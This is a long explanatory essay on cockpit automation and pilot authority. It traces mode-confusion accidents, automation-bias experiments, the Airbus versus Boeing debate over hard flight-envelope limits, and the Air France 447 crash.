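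At least two very similar incidents had already occurred in different countries, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulators knew of them. One airline had banned its pilots from using flight path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. The commission also criticised regulators for judging new cockpits by the first impressions of test pilots, who knew the aircraft better than airline crews would and were unlikely to make the same mistakes.

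French prosecutors brought criminal charges over the missing warning system and the design of the autopilot controls. Flight International reported that a court acquitted Bernard Ziegler, the former chief engineer of Airbus, of the design charges.

### Nagoya, 1994

Unlike the crew at Strasbourg, a pilot on China Airlines Flight 140 struggled against the automation at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, and failed to overcome it. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600, was an older design than the A320 and had conventional control columns.

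The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active, while the first officer pushed the control column forward to try to continue the landing.

The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also adjust the angle of the whole horizontal tail, which has a much stronger effect. As the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the tail almost to its limit to bring the nose up. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in this mode. To leave the mode, the crew had to select another one on the panel.

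The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the tail stayed where it was. The captain took over, could not keep the nose down, and decided to go around after all. With full power and the tail in that position, the aircraft pitched up steeply, lost lift and fell. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Gawron, who mistakenly calls the aircraft an A320, writes that the pilots thought they had completely disengaged the go-around.

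Regulators had long treated physical force as a pilot's last resort against a malfunctioning autopilot. At Nagoya, force made things worse because the pilot and the autopilot were moving different control surfaces. Airbus knew of the danger from earlier incidents, and in 1993 it had offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in go-around mode. It had recommended the change but not as urgent, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

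The question of how a pilot should take back control has persisted. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, which appeared in a Canadian government safety publication, updates Wiener and Curry's list of questions for today's autopilot builders. One of Wang's questions is whether it is safer for a pilot to override an engaged system or to disengage it first.

### Cali, 1995

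American Airlines Flight 965 was flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995 when the controller offered the crew a more direct approach to the runway. They accepted, which left them high, fast and short of time.

The new approach passed over a radio beacon called Rozo, which the crew's chart marked with the letter R. The captain typed "R" into the flight management system and chose the first beacon on the list it displayed, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because the navigation database stored it under its full name.

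The airline's procedures required the first officer to check the change, but the captain executed it without that check. The autopilot turned the Boeing 757 left towards Bogotá, and the aircraft continued to descend among mountains. By the time the crew noticed and turned back, high ground lay between them and Cali. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the crew applied full power and pulled up, but they left the speedbrakes extended. Four of the 163 people on board survived the crash.

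The FAA attributes the accident to the crew's errors in navigation and teamwork, and notes that the warning system worked normally but could not give enough notice because of the shape of the terrain. The autopilot was in a sensible mode but following the wrong target, and no one in the cockpit was confused about the mode. This kind of error is harder to catch than mode confusion because a crew could read every mode on the display correctly and still be heading for the wrong city.

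In 2000 a Miami jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to American Airlines, 17 per cent to Jeppesen, which had supplied the navigation database, and 8 per cent to Honeywell, which had made the flight management computer. In the autopilot cases of the 1960s, courts had seldom held a manufacturer liable without proof of a malfunction. This jury held both suppliers partly responsible for how they had organised the information, although the equipment had not malfunctioned.

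### How well pilots knew their automation

Mode confusion has caused fatal accidents, but accidents alone are not enough to determine how many ordinary pilots are prone to it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, investigated this in simulators.

*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994) tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 simulator. The simulated flight was built around the kinds of situations in which pilots had previously reported being surprised by the automation. During the flight, the pilots carried out set tasks, such as entering a new clearance, and answered questions about what the automation was doing and would do next. They could make the system work in routine conditions, but many had gaps in their understanding that appeared only when something unusual happened and time was short. Some of these pilots did not realise that they had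 such gaps.

Sarter and Woods later repeated the exercise on the more automated A320, with 18 experienced pilots flying a complete simulated flight, and published the results in 2000 as *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. On older aircraft, pilots had often given the automation the wrong instruction. On the A320, the automation also did things that no one had directly told it to do, and pilots more often intervened late or not at all.

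Both experiments used scenarios designed to provoke mode errors, so the results don't show how often such errors occur on ordinary flights. The samples were also small. But the participants were qualified airline pilots on aircraft types they flew at work, and their difficulties closely matched what pilots reported from real flights. According to Gawron, pilots in a large Australian survey published in 1998 did not think that automation had gone too far, but they reported trouble selecting and keeping track of modes. Some also described entering false data to make the automation do what they wanted.

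### Following a machine that is wrong

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how pilots respond when a computer contradicts correct information in front of them. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss a problem that it does not flag.

*Automation Bias* (1998) reports an experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator and some of the automation failed. In some cases the system did not correctly load an instruction from air traffic control, such as a new altitude or heading. The displays showed the error, but no alarm sounded. The pilots missed more than half of these failures. Later in the flight, a computer message falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments remained normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered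 seeing some other sign of fire, although the simulator had not shown one.

The false memories make it harder to learn from such errors, because pilots who believe they checked have no reason to check more carefully next time. The experiment had two important limitations, as the pilots flew alone and there was no control group without automation.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simple flying task with several gauges to watch. Half of them also had a computer aid, usually right, that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges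 showed to be wrong, about 65 per cent followed it.

In another study published in 2000, the same group found that students working in pairs were just as likely as students working alone to miss events and follow bad advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing events that the aid missed. Unlike the students, airline crews have assigned roles and years of practice at checking each other, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will prevent these errors.

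The researchers also tested whether responsibility makes people more careful, which is the main assumption behind the law on pilots in command. In the 1998 experiment, telling some of the pilots to expect to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

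The difference may arise because airline pilots already feel responsible, so an extra reminder adds little. Something else, such as conscientiousness, may also explain the link between feeling accountable and checking. Responsibility seems to help when a person has taken it to heart and connects it with a specific duty to check, but simply telling professionals that they are responsible may achieve little.

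### The 1996 report and the redesigns

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team of US and European specialists to study how crews interacted with automation in the then-current generation of airliners. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, appeared in June 1996 and made 51 recommendations.

The team found two broad weaknesses. Pilots did not always understand what the automation could do, what mode it was in or why it behaved as it did, and they differed over when to use it and when to switch it off. They also sometimes lost track of the aircraft's state, including its speed and height above the terrain. Because these problems occurred in aircraft from every major manufacturer, the team did not attribute them to one company's design philosophy.

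According to the team, designers and regulators lacked good methods for predicting human error, airlines gave too little training in how the automation worked, and organisations did not share what they learned from incidents. It did not attribute the problems to careless pilots. The French commission had reached much the same conclusions after Strasbourg.

Some of the fixes were simple. Airbus changed the A320's display window to show vertical speed in full, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300" and no longer resembles an angle. According to the FAA, regulators never issued an order requiring the change. The French regulator did require the A300-600 modification that Airbus had offered before the Nagoya crash.

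From April 1992, Air Inter no longer paired two pilots who were new to the A320, which generally meant having fewer than 300 hours on the type. The controls stayed the same, but at least one pilot in each cockpit now had some experience of how they could mislead.

The Cali accident led regulators to require a better ground warning system. The older equipment measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. The new equipment compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier. The warning does not depend on why the aircraft is in the wrong place, so it is useful against a wrong mode, a wrong beacon and many other mistakes.

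Changing the certification rules took longer. In 2006, twelve years after the Nagoya crash, the FAA revised its autopilot rule to require manufacturers to design the controls and displays to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing. The rule's present requirement on overriding an autopilot by force dates from the same revision.

These changes removed some specific traps, but the pilot still had to supervise a system with many modes. Gawron reports that in 2013 a working group of regulators and industry experts found that pilots were still confusing autopilot modes and sometimes relied too much on automation. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had crashed short of the runway at San Francisco that July after its crew misunderstood what the automatic throttle would do.

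## Computers that can refuse or overrule a pilot, 1988 to 2008

The redesigns after Strasbourg and Nagoya made it easier for crews to see what the autopilot was doing and to disconnect it. On an Airbus A320, however, computers remain between the pilot and the control surfaces even after the autopilot is disconnected. The A320 entered service in 1988 with envelope protection, which is software that prevents or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, angle or load. Airbus chose to prevent such commands, so when a captain pulls the stick all the way back, the software limits how far the aircraft responds.

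Aviation law gave the captain of an A320 the same final authority as the captain of any older airliner, but the aircraft's computers prevented the captain from rolling it upside down or, in normal conditions, stalling it. Hardly anyone wants an airline pilot to do either, but people disagreed about whether the pilot or the designer should make the final decision in rare emergencies when a pilot might need to exceed a limit.

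### Hard limits on the A320

On older aircraft the pilot's controls move the control surfaces more or less directly. In an A320 in flight, the pilot pulls or pushes the stick to request a load factor, which is lift divided by weight and equals 1 g in level flight. The computers move the surfaces to produce that load factor, and they hold 1 g if the pilot lets go of the stick.

The software limits what the pilot can request. SKYbrary's aviation safety page *Flight Control Laws* describes these limits mainly for the A330, which is closely related to the A320. *A320 Flight Control Laws*, a set of study notes for pilots, gives the A320's bank angles.

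| What the software limits | Limit in normal conditions |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps retracted | Between −1 g and 2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps extended | Between 0 g and 2 g |
| Bank angle | 67 degrees, falling to 45 when stall protection is active and 40 when overspeed protection is active |
| Nose angle | 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down |
| Angle of attack | Slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls, which varies with the flap setting |

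A level turn banked more steeply than 67 degrees would exceed the load limit even if there were no bank limit. The load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which comes to about 2.6 g at 67 degrees.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A larger angle gives more lift until the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing. The wing then stalls and lift drops sharply. When the aircraft gets close to the stall angle, the pilot uses the stick to request an angle of attack instead of a load, and pulling fully back gives the maximum safe angle. This protection takes priority over all the others. The automatic throttle may also apply full power.

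Software can't supply height or speed that the aircraft does not have. In June 1988 an Air France crew flew a new A320 very slowly past an air show at Habsheim, too low for the function that automatically adds engine power to work. The crew added power too late, and the aircraft sank into trees, killing three people.

### How the protections drop away

The limits depend on sensors and computers that can fail, so Airbus wrote several control laws, the sets of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

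Normal law has all the protections. After some failures the aircraft changes to alternate law, which has fewer. One version on the A330 keeps the limits on load and bank but loses the limit on nose angle. It also replaces automatic stall protection with a stall warning and a tendency for the nose to drop at low speed. A more degraded version, which follows the failure of both engines or of two of the three air data units, also loses the bank limit. Direct law has no protections. The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand.

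According to Airbus (2023), the normal-law protections remain after any single system failure, but some or all can be lost after certain multiple failures. SKYbrary's list for the A330, however, includes some single faults, such as a fault in an elevator, that are enough to put the aircraft into alternate law.

Pilots therefore have the most freedom when the equipment is working worst. They also have to know which control law is active, because the same stick movement can be right in one and dangerous in another. Under Airbus guidance (2023), crews who need to avoid an obstacle should pull the stick fully back "without any limitation". But if a stall warning sounds, they must immediately start the stall recovery procedure, because the aircraft may have changed to a law without stall protection. Air France 447 changed to such a law over the Atlantic in 2009.

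This is a more dangerous form of mode confusion than mistaking the autopilot mode, which leaves a crew surprised by where the aircraft goes. A crew that is wrong about the control law may be relying on a limit that no longer applies.

### Soft limits on the Boeing 777

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with protections that a pilot can overpower. As the aircraft approaches a limit, its computers sound or display warnings and make the controls harder to move. A pilot who keeps pulling can go past the limit. SKYbrary describes the principle as warning pilots that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, but not blocking the command.

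As in older cockpits, the Boeing 777's autopilot moves the control column and wheel, so the pilots can see and feel what it is doing, whereas an Airbus sidestick does not show the autopilot's inputs. If a pilot overrides the 777's autopilot by force, the computers disconnect it, which avoids the kind of conflict between pilot and autopilot that occurred at Nagoya. The pilot can also use a guarded switch to disconnect the primary flight computers and take direct control.

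In ordinary manual flying, the 777's computers still calculate how far each control surface should move. After some failures the aircraft loses its envelope protection, as an Airbus can. Boeing and Airbus differ mainly in what happens when a pilot insists on exceeding a limit.

### The argument over the last half g

*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reported a dispute between John Lauber, head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

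Lauber started from the two types of airliner accident that killed the most people, loss of control and flying a working aircraft into the ground. Airbus had asked what fly-by-wire could do about them. An A320 pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can immediately pull fully back without worrying about stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The aircraft pitches up to the best angle of attack, retracts the speedbrakes and applies take-off power. According to Lauber, this manoeuvre loses less height than manual control would, and in most such accidents about 100 feet makes the difference between survival and death. The American Airlines crew that crashed near Cali had pulled up with their speedbrakes still extended.

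A pilot flying toward a mountain in an aircraft without hard limits must pull up hard enough to clear it without stalling the wing. The pilot must judge this while frightened and with almost no practice, since an ordinary airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in an entire career. Lauber said of an aircraft with hard limits, "You don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane."

Rogers objected that the 2.5 g limit is well below what the structure can probably take. Designers add a 50 per cent margin, which brings the figure to about 3.8 g. He conceded that going beyond that might damage the aircraft, but said its integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a button on the stick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

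The button would help only at high speed, because the lift a wing can produce rises with the square of speed. An aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed, which is typical of a landing approach, can reach only about 1.7 g before it stalls. To reach 2.5 g, it must fly at nearly 1.6 times its stalling speed. The button would therefore do nothing for a slow aircraft near the ground, which would stall before reaching the 2.5 g limit. It could help a fast aircraft a great deal. One g of lift supports the aircraft's weight, so raising the limit from 2.5 g to 3.5 g increases the upward acceleration from 1.5 g to 2.5 g, or by two-thirds.

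Lauber replied that another half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one, and that there was no data on which to base training for the button. Rogers also argued that Airbus engineers evidently expected an A320 might end up outside the envelope, perhaps after violent wake turbulence, because they had written a separate control law for aircraft in abnormal attitudes. When asked whether there were circumstances the designers had not foreseen, Lauber said there probably were.

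The two men were weighing different risks. Hard limits protect against the average pilot's poor judgement near the edge of the flight envelope, which is a common failing, while soft limits let a pilot exceed them to escape an emergency that nobody imagined. Such an emergency doesn't appear in accident statistics until it happens.

### Billings's case for the pilot

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who had worked with pilots and controllers for 35 years, gave the fullest explanation of why the pilot should have final authority. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he thanked reviewers including Lauber, then at the NTSB, and Rogers for commenting on drafts.

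Billings started from the legal rule. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for a flight's safety, so the pilot must be in command. He drew these further requirements from that:

1. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, with an active role in flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that do.
2. To be involved, the pilot must be informed, but not with so much data that the important facts get lost.
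3. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
4. The automation must therefore be predictable, since a pilot can recognise abnormal behaviour only by knowing what normal behaviour looks like.
5. The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
6. Each party, human or machine, must know what the others intend.

The list gives the automation a part in catching the pilot's mistakes. Billings wanted warnings, checks, and designs that trapped errors or softened their effects. But he thought the automation should not be able to become "insubordinate". His example was an electronic engine controller that cut an engine to idle when it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working.

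He advised designers not to stop pilots from exceeding normal limits in an emergency "without truly compelling reasons". He wrote that hard limits put designers rather than pilots in ultimate command. He preferred the approach of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner that let pilots override its limits by pushing or pulling harder on the controls. He also asked whether pilots who felt protected from their own errors would become less careful about the limits.

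Billings thought the A320 took some power from its crew but also left them some. It would not start a programmed descent from cruise until a pilot told it to, and he knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. He called this management by consent, as opposed to management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless someone objects. He liked consent because it keeps the pilot involved, but warned that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory.

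He wrote that people could handle new situations and that computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood areas, which is less true now than it was in 1991. His other reason, which has held up better, was that computers fail in ways their designers did not predict, and someone has to notice and carry on with the flight.

His evidence against hard limits was thin. He cited a wide-body jet whose pilot had to bank at 50 degrees to avoid a collision, but an A320 would ordinarily permit that turn. He also cited pilots who had exceeded the permitted load and landed a damaged aircraft. He admitted that such emergencies are so rare that it is hard to find empirical support for either philosophy.

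### China Airlines 006, 1985

The best known of those damaged aircraft was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP, an older design with neither kind of envelope protection. On 19 February 1985 it was carrying 274 people towards Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened next from flight recorder data.

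The dead engine pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots usually correct this with rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further left as the aircraft slowed. After about a minute it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees, and the aircraft began to roll right anyway. The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling speed and never applied rudder. By the time he had disconnected the autopilot and tried to level the wings, the aircraft was going out of control. It rolled over and dived into cloud, with its nose at one point almost 70 degrees below the horizon.

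The forces reached 4.8 g and then 5.1 g, twice the usual design limit, and large parts of the tail broke off. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Pilots who wanted an override used this flight as their example. It shows that an airliner can survive loads far beyond its limit, but not that the crew needed those loads to survive. The load peaked twice, at about 30,500 and 19,000 feet, while the captain was in cloud and did not know which way up the aircraft was. He recovered after leaving the cloud at 11,000 feet, when he could see the horizon. The hard pulls slowed the descent, and with a 2.5 g limit the aircraft might not have had enough height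 to recover, but the record is not enough to tell.

Lauber argued that an Airbus A340 would never have reached that point, because its protections would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed as it slowed. This is a manufacturer's hypothetical, but it is plausible because the 747 lost speed gradually for minutes before it rolled over. The accident is better evidence for protections that act early than for letting pilots pull 5 g.

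### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008 the protections caused an accident. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later the nose dropped sharply and threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

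The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to the way the flight computers checked the angle of attack, which they received from three independent sources. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains the method:

1. If all three values agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If either of the first two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
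3. After that they went back to the live data.

This handled almost every fault, but if a second false spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real. The faulty unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another, and it marked the result as valid. The computers acted as though the wing were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

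The command lasted less than two seconds. The captain pulled back on his stick and later said the aircraft did not respond at first. Overpowering the software would probably not have prevented most of these injuries, because people hit the ceiling almost at once. The better argument for an override is that the computers pushed the nose down again, less severely, two minutes and forty-one seconds later. By then the crew knew that something was badly wrong, but they had no procedure for this fault and no single switch like the 777's that would have given them direct control.

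The ATSB classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and one such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 was within the limit regulators accepted for that class. A single event is a weak basis for a rate, but it shows that a system can meet its failure target and still do something no one designed it to do. Reviews, safety analysis and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed the flaw. False angle-of-attack readings later triggered the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

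### US Airways 1549, 2009

Three months later, on 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 soon after it took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger decided that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

Early in the emergency, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. NTSB investigators concluded that this kept the aircraft in normal law, with its protections working. He was then so busy that the aircraft flew slower than he intended, and stall protection was active close to the water. In the last seconds he pulled the stick fully back, which the investigators found he could do without any risk of a stall.

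They also found that the protection had weakened his final command. A damping function in its software, meant to prevent slow swings in speed and height, kept the nose from rising as far as he had commanded with the stick. The aircraft hit the water while descending at about 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification for ditching, and the impact tore open the underside of the rear fuselage. Sullenberger later said that a little more lift had been available and that the software had kept him from using it.

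This accident is about as fair a test as a real accident can be, and it supports both sides. Without protection, the slow glide could have ended in a stall, and the NTSB attributed much of the hard landing to the low speed rather than to the software. But the designers had not written the damping function with a powerless river landing in mind, which is the kind of gap Rogers had worried about.

### Überlingen, 2002

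Airliners also carry computers, such as the collision-avoidance system, that tell the pilot what to do but leave the pilot physically free to ignore them. This system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, estimates when another one will be closest, and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision may be less than about half a minute away. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

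On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the 757's issued an instruction to descend. The 757 crew complied. The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard both flights.

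German investigators found that the guidance on the collision-avoidance equipment was incomplete and partly contradictory, so neither the controller nor the Tupolev crew had clear rules to rely on. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important means of avoiding a collision and the equipment as an additional aid. The controller could not see the instructions the equipment had given either crew. Billings had written eleven years earlier that each party must know what the others intend.

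In 2003, ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow the computer's instruction at once, even if a controller says the opposite, and must never manoeuvre against it. The crew tells the controller as soon as possible, and the controller stops trying to direct the aircraft until the conflict is over.

The rule is this strict mainly because the two aircraft must coordinate. An instruction to climb is safe because the other crew is being told to descend, so a pilot who ignores it may fly into the path of a crew that is obeying. The computer also has more recent information than a controller whose radar picture updates every few seconds, and there is no time for discussion.

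Pilots keep some discretion over the computer's collision-avoidance instructions. A crew may refuse one that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over these instructions. On most aircraft a pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, although in 2009 European regulators approved a system that lets the Airbus A380's autopilot fly it. The pilot in command is still responsible for avoiding the collision, but now needs a specific safety reason, rather than mere disagreement, to disregard the computer.

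### Authority over goals and over movements

Airbus's software physically limits a pilot's actions, while the collision rule restricts which actions are permitted. In both cases the captain still chooses the destination, decides whether to land and judges which risks to accept, but gives up some control over how the aircraft moves at a particular moment.

Lauber compared hard limits to the anti-skid brakes on an airliner. The pilot decides to stop, the system adjusts the pressure on the wheels, and no one thinks the pilot has lost command. Rogers answered that pilots work the brakes with their feet and can switch the anti-skid system off. He thought pilots' authority over the goal was secure only if they could also take back control of the aircraft's movement.

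The distinction between choosing a goal and controlling the aircraft's movements usually holds. Sullenberger chose the river, and the Qantas captain chose to divert to the nearest suitable airport, whatever the software was doing to the controls. But the distinction fails when the goal depends on a single movement. If a pilot is a few seconds from a mountain, a limit on how hard the aircraft can pull up could prevent it from missing the mountain. Computers working from false data can also defeat the goal that the limits were meant to serve.

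A pilot who gives up control of the aircraft's movements remains in command only if the software responds predictably and the pilot has a practical way to disengage it when it is wrong. Predictability takes training as well as good design. In Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship*, an airline pilot complains that the industry treats the pilot as an operator of systems "that he is no longer expected to understand", even though the law treats him as the final authority.

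Billings made a stronger moral claim in conversation, which Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM*: it is wrong to hold a controller responsible for something over which the controller lacks full authority. Aviation law has never gone that far, since a captain is responsible for the flight even while the autopilot is flying. Billings's principle is easier to defend if pilots are responsible for the goals of a flight and designers are responsible for movements that the pilot could neither foresee nor stop. The Qantas investigation divided responsibility this way. The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate and traced the nose-down commands to the data fault and the software, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm.

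## Two crashes in which crews could not take over, 2009 and 2013

On the night of 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The engines worked normally and the aircraft was fully controllable. Four minutes and 23 seconds later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, used the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

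### Before the autopilot disconnected

Flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, carried three pilots so that each could rest. The captain left the cockpit about eight minutes before the trouble began, as the aircraft approached a band of tropical storms, and gave no specific instructions for crossing it. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, to take command while he slept. That co-pilot was 32 and had 807 hours on the aircraft type, while the co-pilot in the left-hand seat had 4,479 hours and a post in the airline's operations centre. Leadership soon passed to the more experienced man, but nobody formally transferred command.

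An airliner calculates its speed from the readings of pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them, and the displayed speed then drops sharply while the real speed stays the same. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

Airbus had warned of such icing in a technical note in 1995, according to a post on an aviation blog, Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), and Air France recorded nine incidents between May 2008 and March 2009. The airline had just started to fit a newer probe, which was better in heavy rain but offered little extra protection against ice crystals. This aircraft was due to receive it on returning to Paris. (The handling of these warnings led a Paris appeal court to convict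 both companies of involuntary manslaughter in 2026.)

### The first minute

At 2:10:05 Universal Time, the computers detected unreliable speed measurements, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The automatic throttle disconnected within seconds. The flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no stall protection.

The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was already rolling to the right in light turbulence. He moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled the nose up.

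The icing also made his altitude display show a false loss of about 300 feet, and the BEA thought he may have been trying to regain his cruising height. That could explain the first pull but not why he kept pulling. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate an airliner can reach at that altitude only by losing speed.

Investigators simulated this part of the flight without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The crew needed to do little more than gently level the wings.

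Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot monitoring said, "we've lost the speeds". He then read out the failure messages on the central display. These listed consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, but not the disagreement between the speeds that the computers had detected. He noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

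The two sidesticks on an A330 are not linked, so one pilot's stick does not move when the other pilot pulls. The pilot monitoring could not easily see how his colleague was moving the stick, especially at night, so he had to infer it from the instruments while trying to diagnose the failure.

| Seconds after disconnection | State of the aircraft | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cruising at 35,000 feet and starting to roll | Autopilot alarm, with no explanation of the cause |
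| 5 to 8 | Nose rising | Two stall warnings, each lasting a second or less |
| 31 | Around 37,000 feet and climbing | Left-hand speed correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 | About 37,500 feet and still climbing | Start of a continuous stall warning |
| 52 | Very close to a stall or already in one | Probably strong vibration |
| About 61 | Near its highest point, about 38,000 feet | All three speeds correct and in agreement, at 185 knots |
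| 97 | Falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute | Captain returns, speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| 252 | Close to the sea | Ground proximity warnings |
| 263 | Impact | |

The icing had therefore left the crew without correct speed readings for about a minute at most. By the time all three displays agreed, the stall warning had been sounding for about fifteen seconds, and although the instruments were working again, the pilots no longer trusted or understood them.

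### A warning that returned when the nose dropped

The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack. The sensors that measure it need enough airflow to work, so the software rejected their readings whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. This prevented false alarms but also silenced the warning in a very deep stall.

Flight 447 fell with its nose up and the air meeting its wings at about 40 degrees. This brought the measured speeds below the threshold for valid readings, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling back on the stick, which stopped the warning.

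The captain came back just as the warning first stopped. He had missed the climb, and the aircraft was close to its altitude when he left. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. He could see that the nose was raised and the aircraft was descending very rapidly, but he never identified the stall.

It was also unclear who was flying. Five seconds before the captain arrived, the pilot monitoring said he was taking control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. Later, both of them moved their sticks at the same time.

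The crew could have avoided the stall by stopping the climb and lowering the nose before the continuous stall warning began. For a short time afterwards, they could still have brought the aircraft back within its limits by pushing firmly forward. Instead, the pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling back. Over the next minute, the automatic trim tilted the horizontal tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. The BEA considered it "doubtless already too late" when the captain came in. By about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only a very determined crew that understood the stall might have recovered.

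### Why the crew did not recover

The BEA listed inappropriate control inputs among the events that led to the crash, but it did not attribute the crash to pilot error alone or name dependence on automation as a cause. Its evidence is relevant to four possible explanations.

The best-supported explanation is that nobody had taught the co-pilots the skill they needed. They had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, in simulator sessions where they expected the stall warning. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the wing in normal cruise is only about 1.5 degrees from the angle that triggers the warning. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speeds, but it did not include the stream of failure messages that appeared over the Atlantic. They never called for the unreliable-speed procedure, which required switching off the automatic aids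 and setting a known pitch and power.

There is less evidence that they had lost a skill they once had. The left-hand co-pilot had made only nine landings in six months, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly. But landings are a poor measure of handling at 35,000 feet, and the BEA had no earlier measurement of either man's high-altitude flying for comparison.

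The displays made the situation harder to understand. Nothing in the cockpit showed the angle of attack, and the marker for the stall speed had disappeared from the speed scale. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, competing for the pilots' attention.

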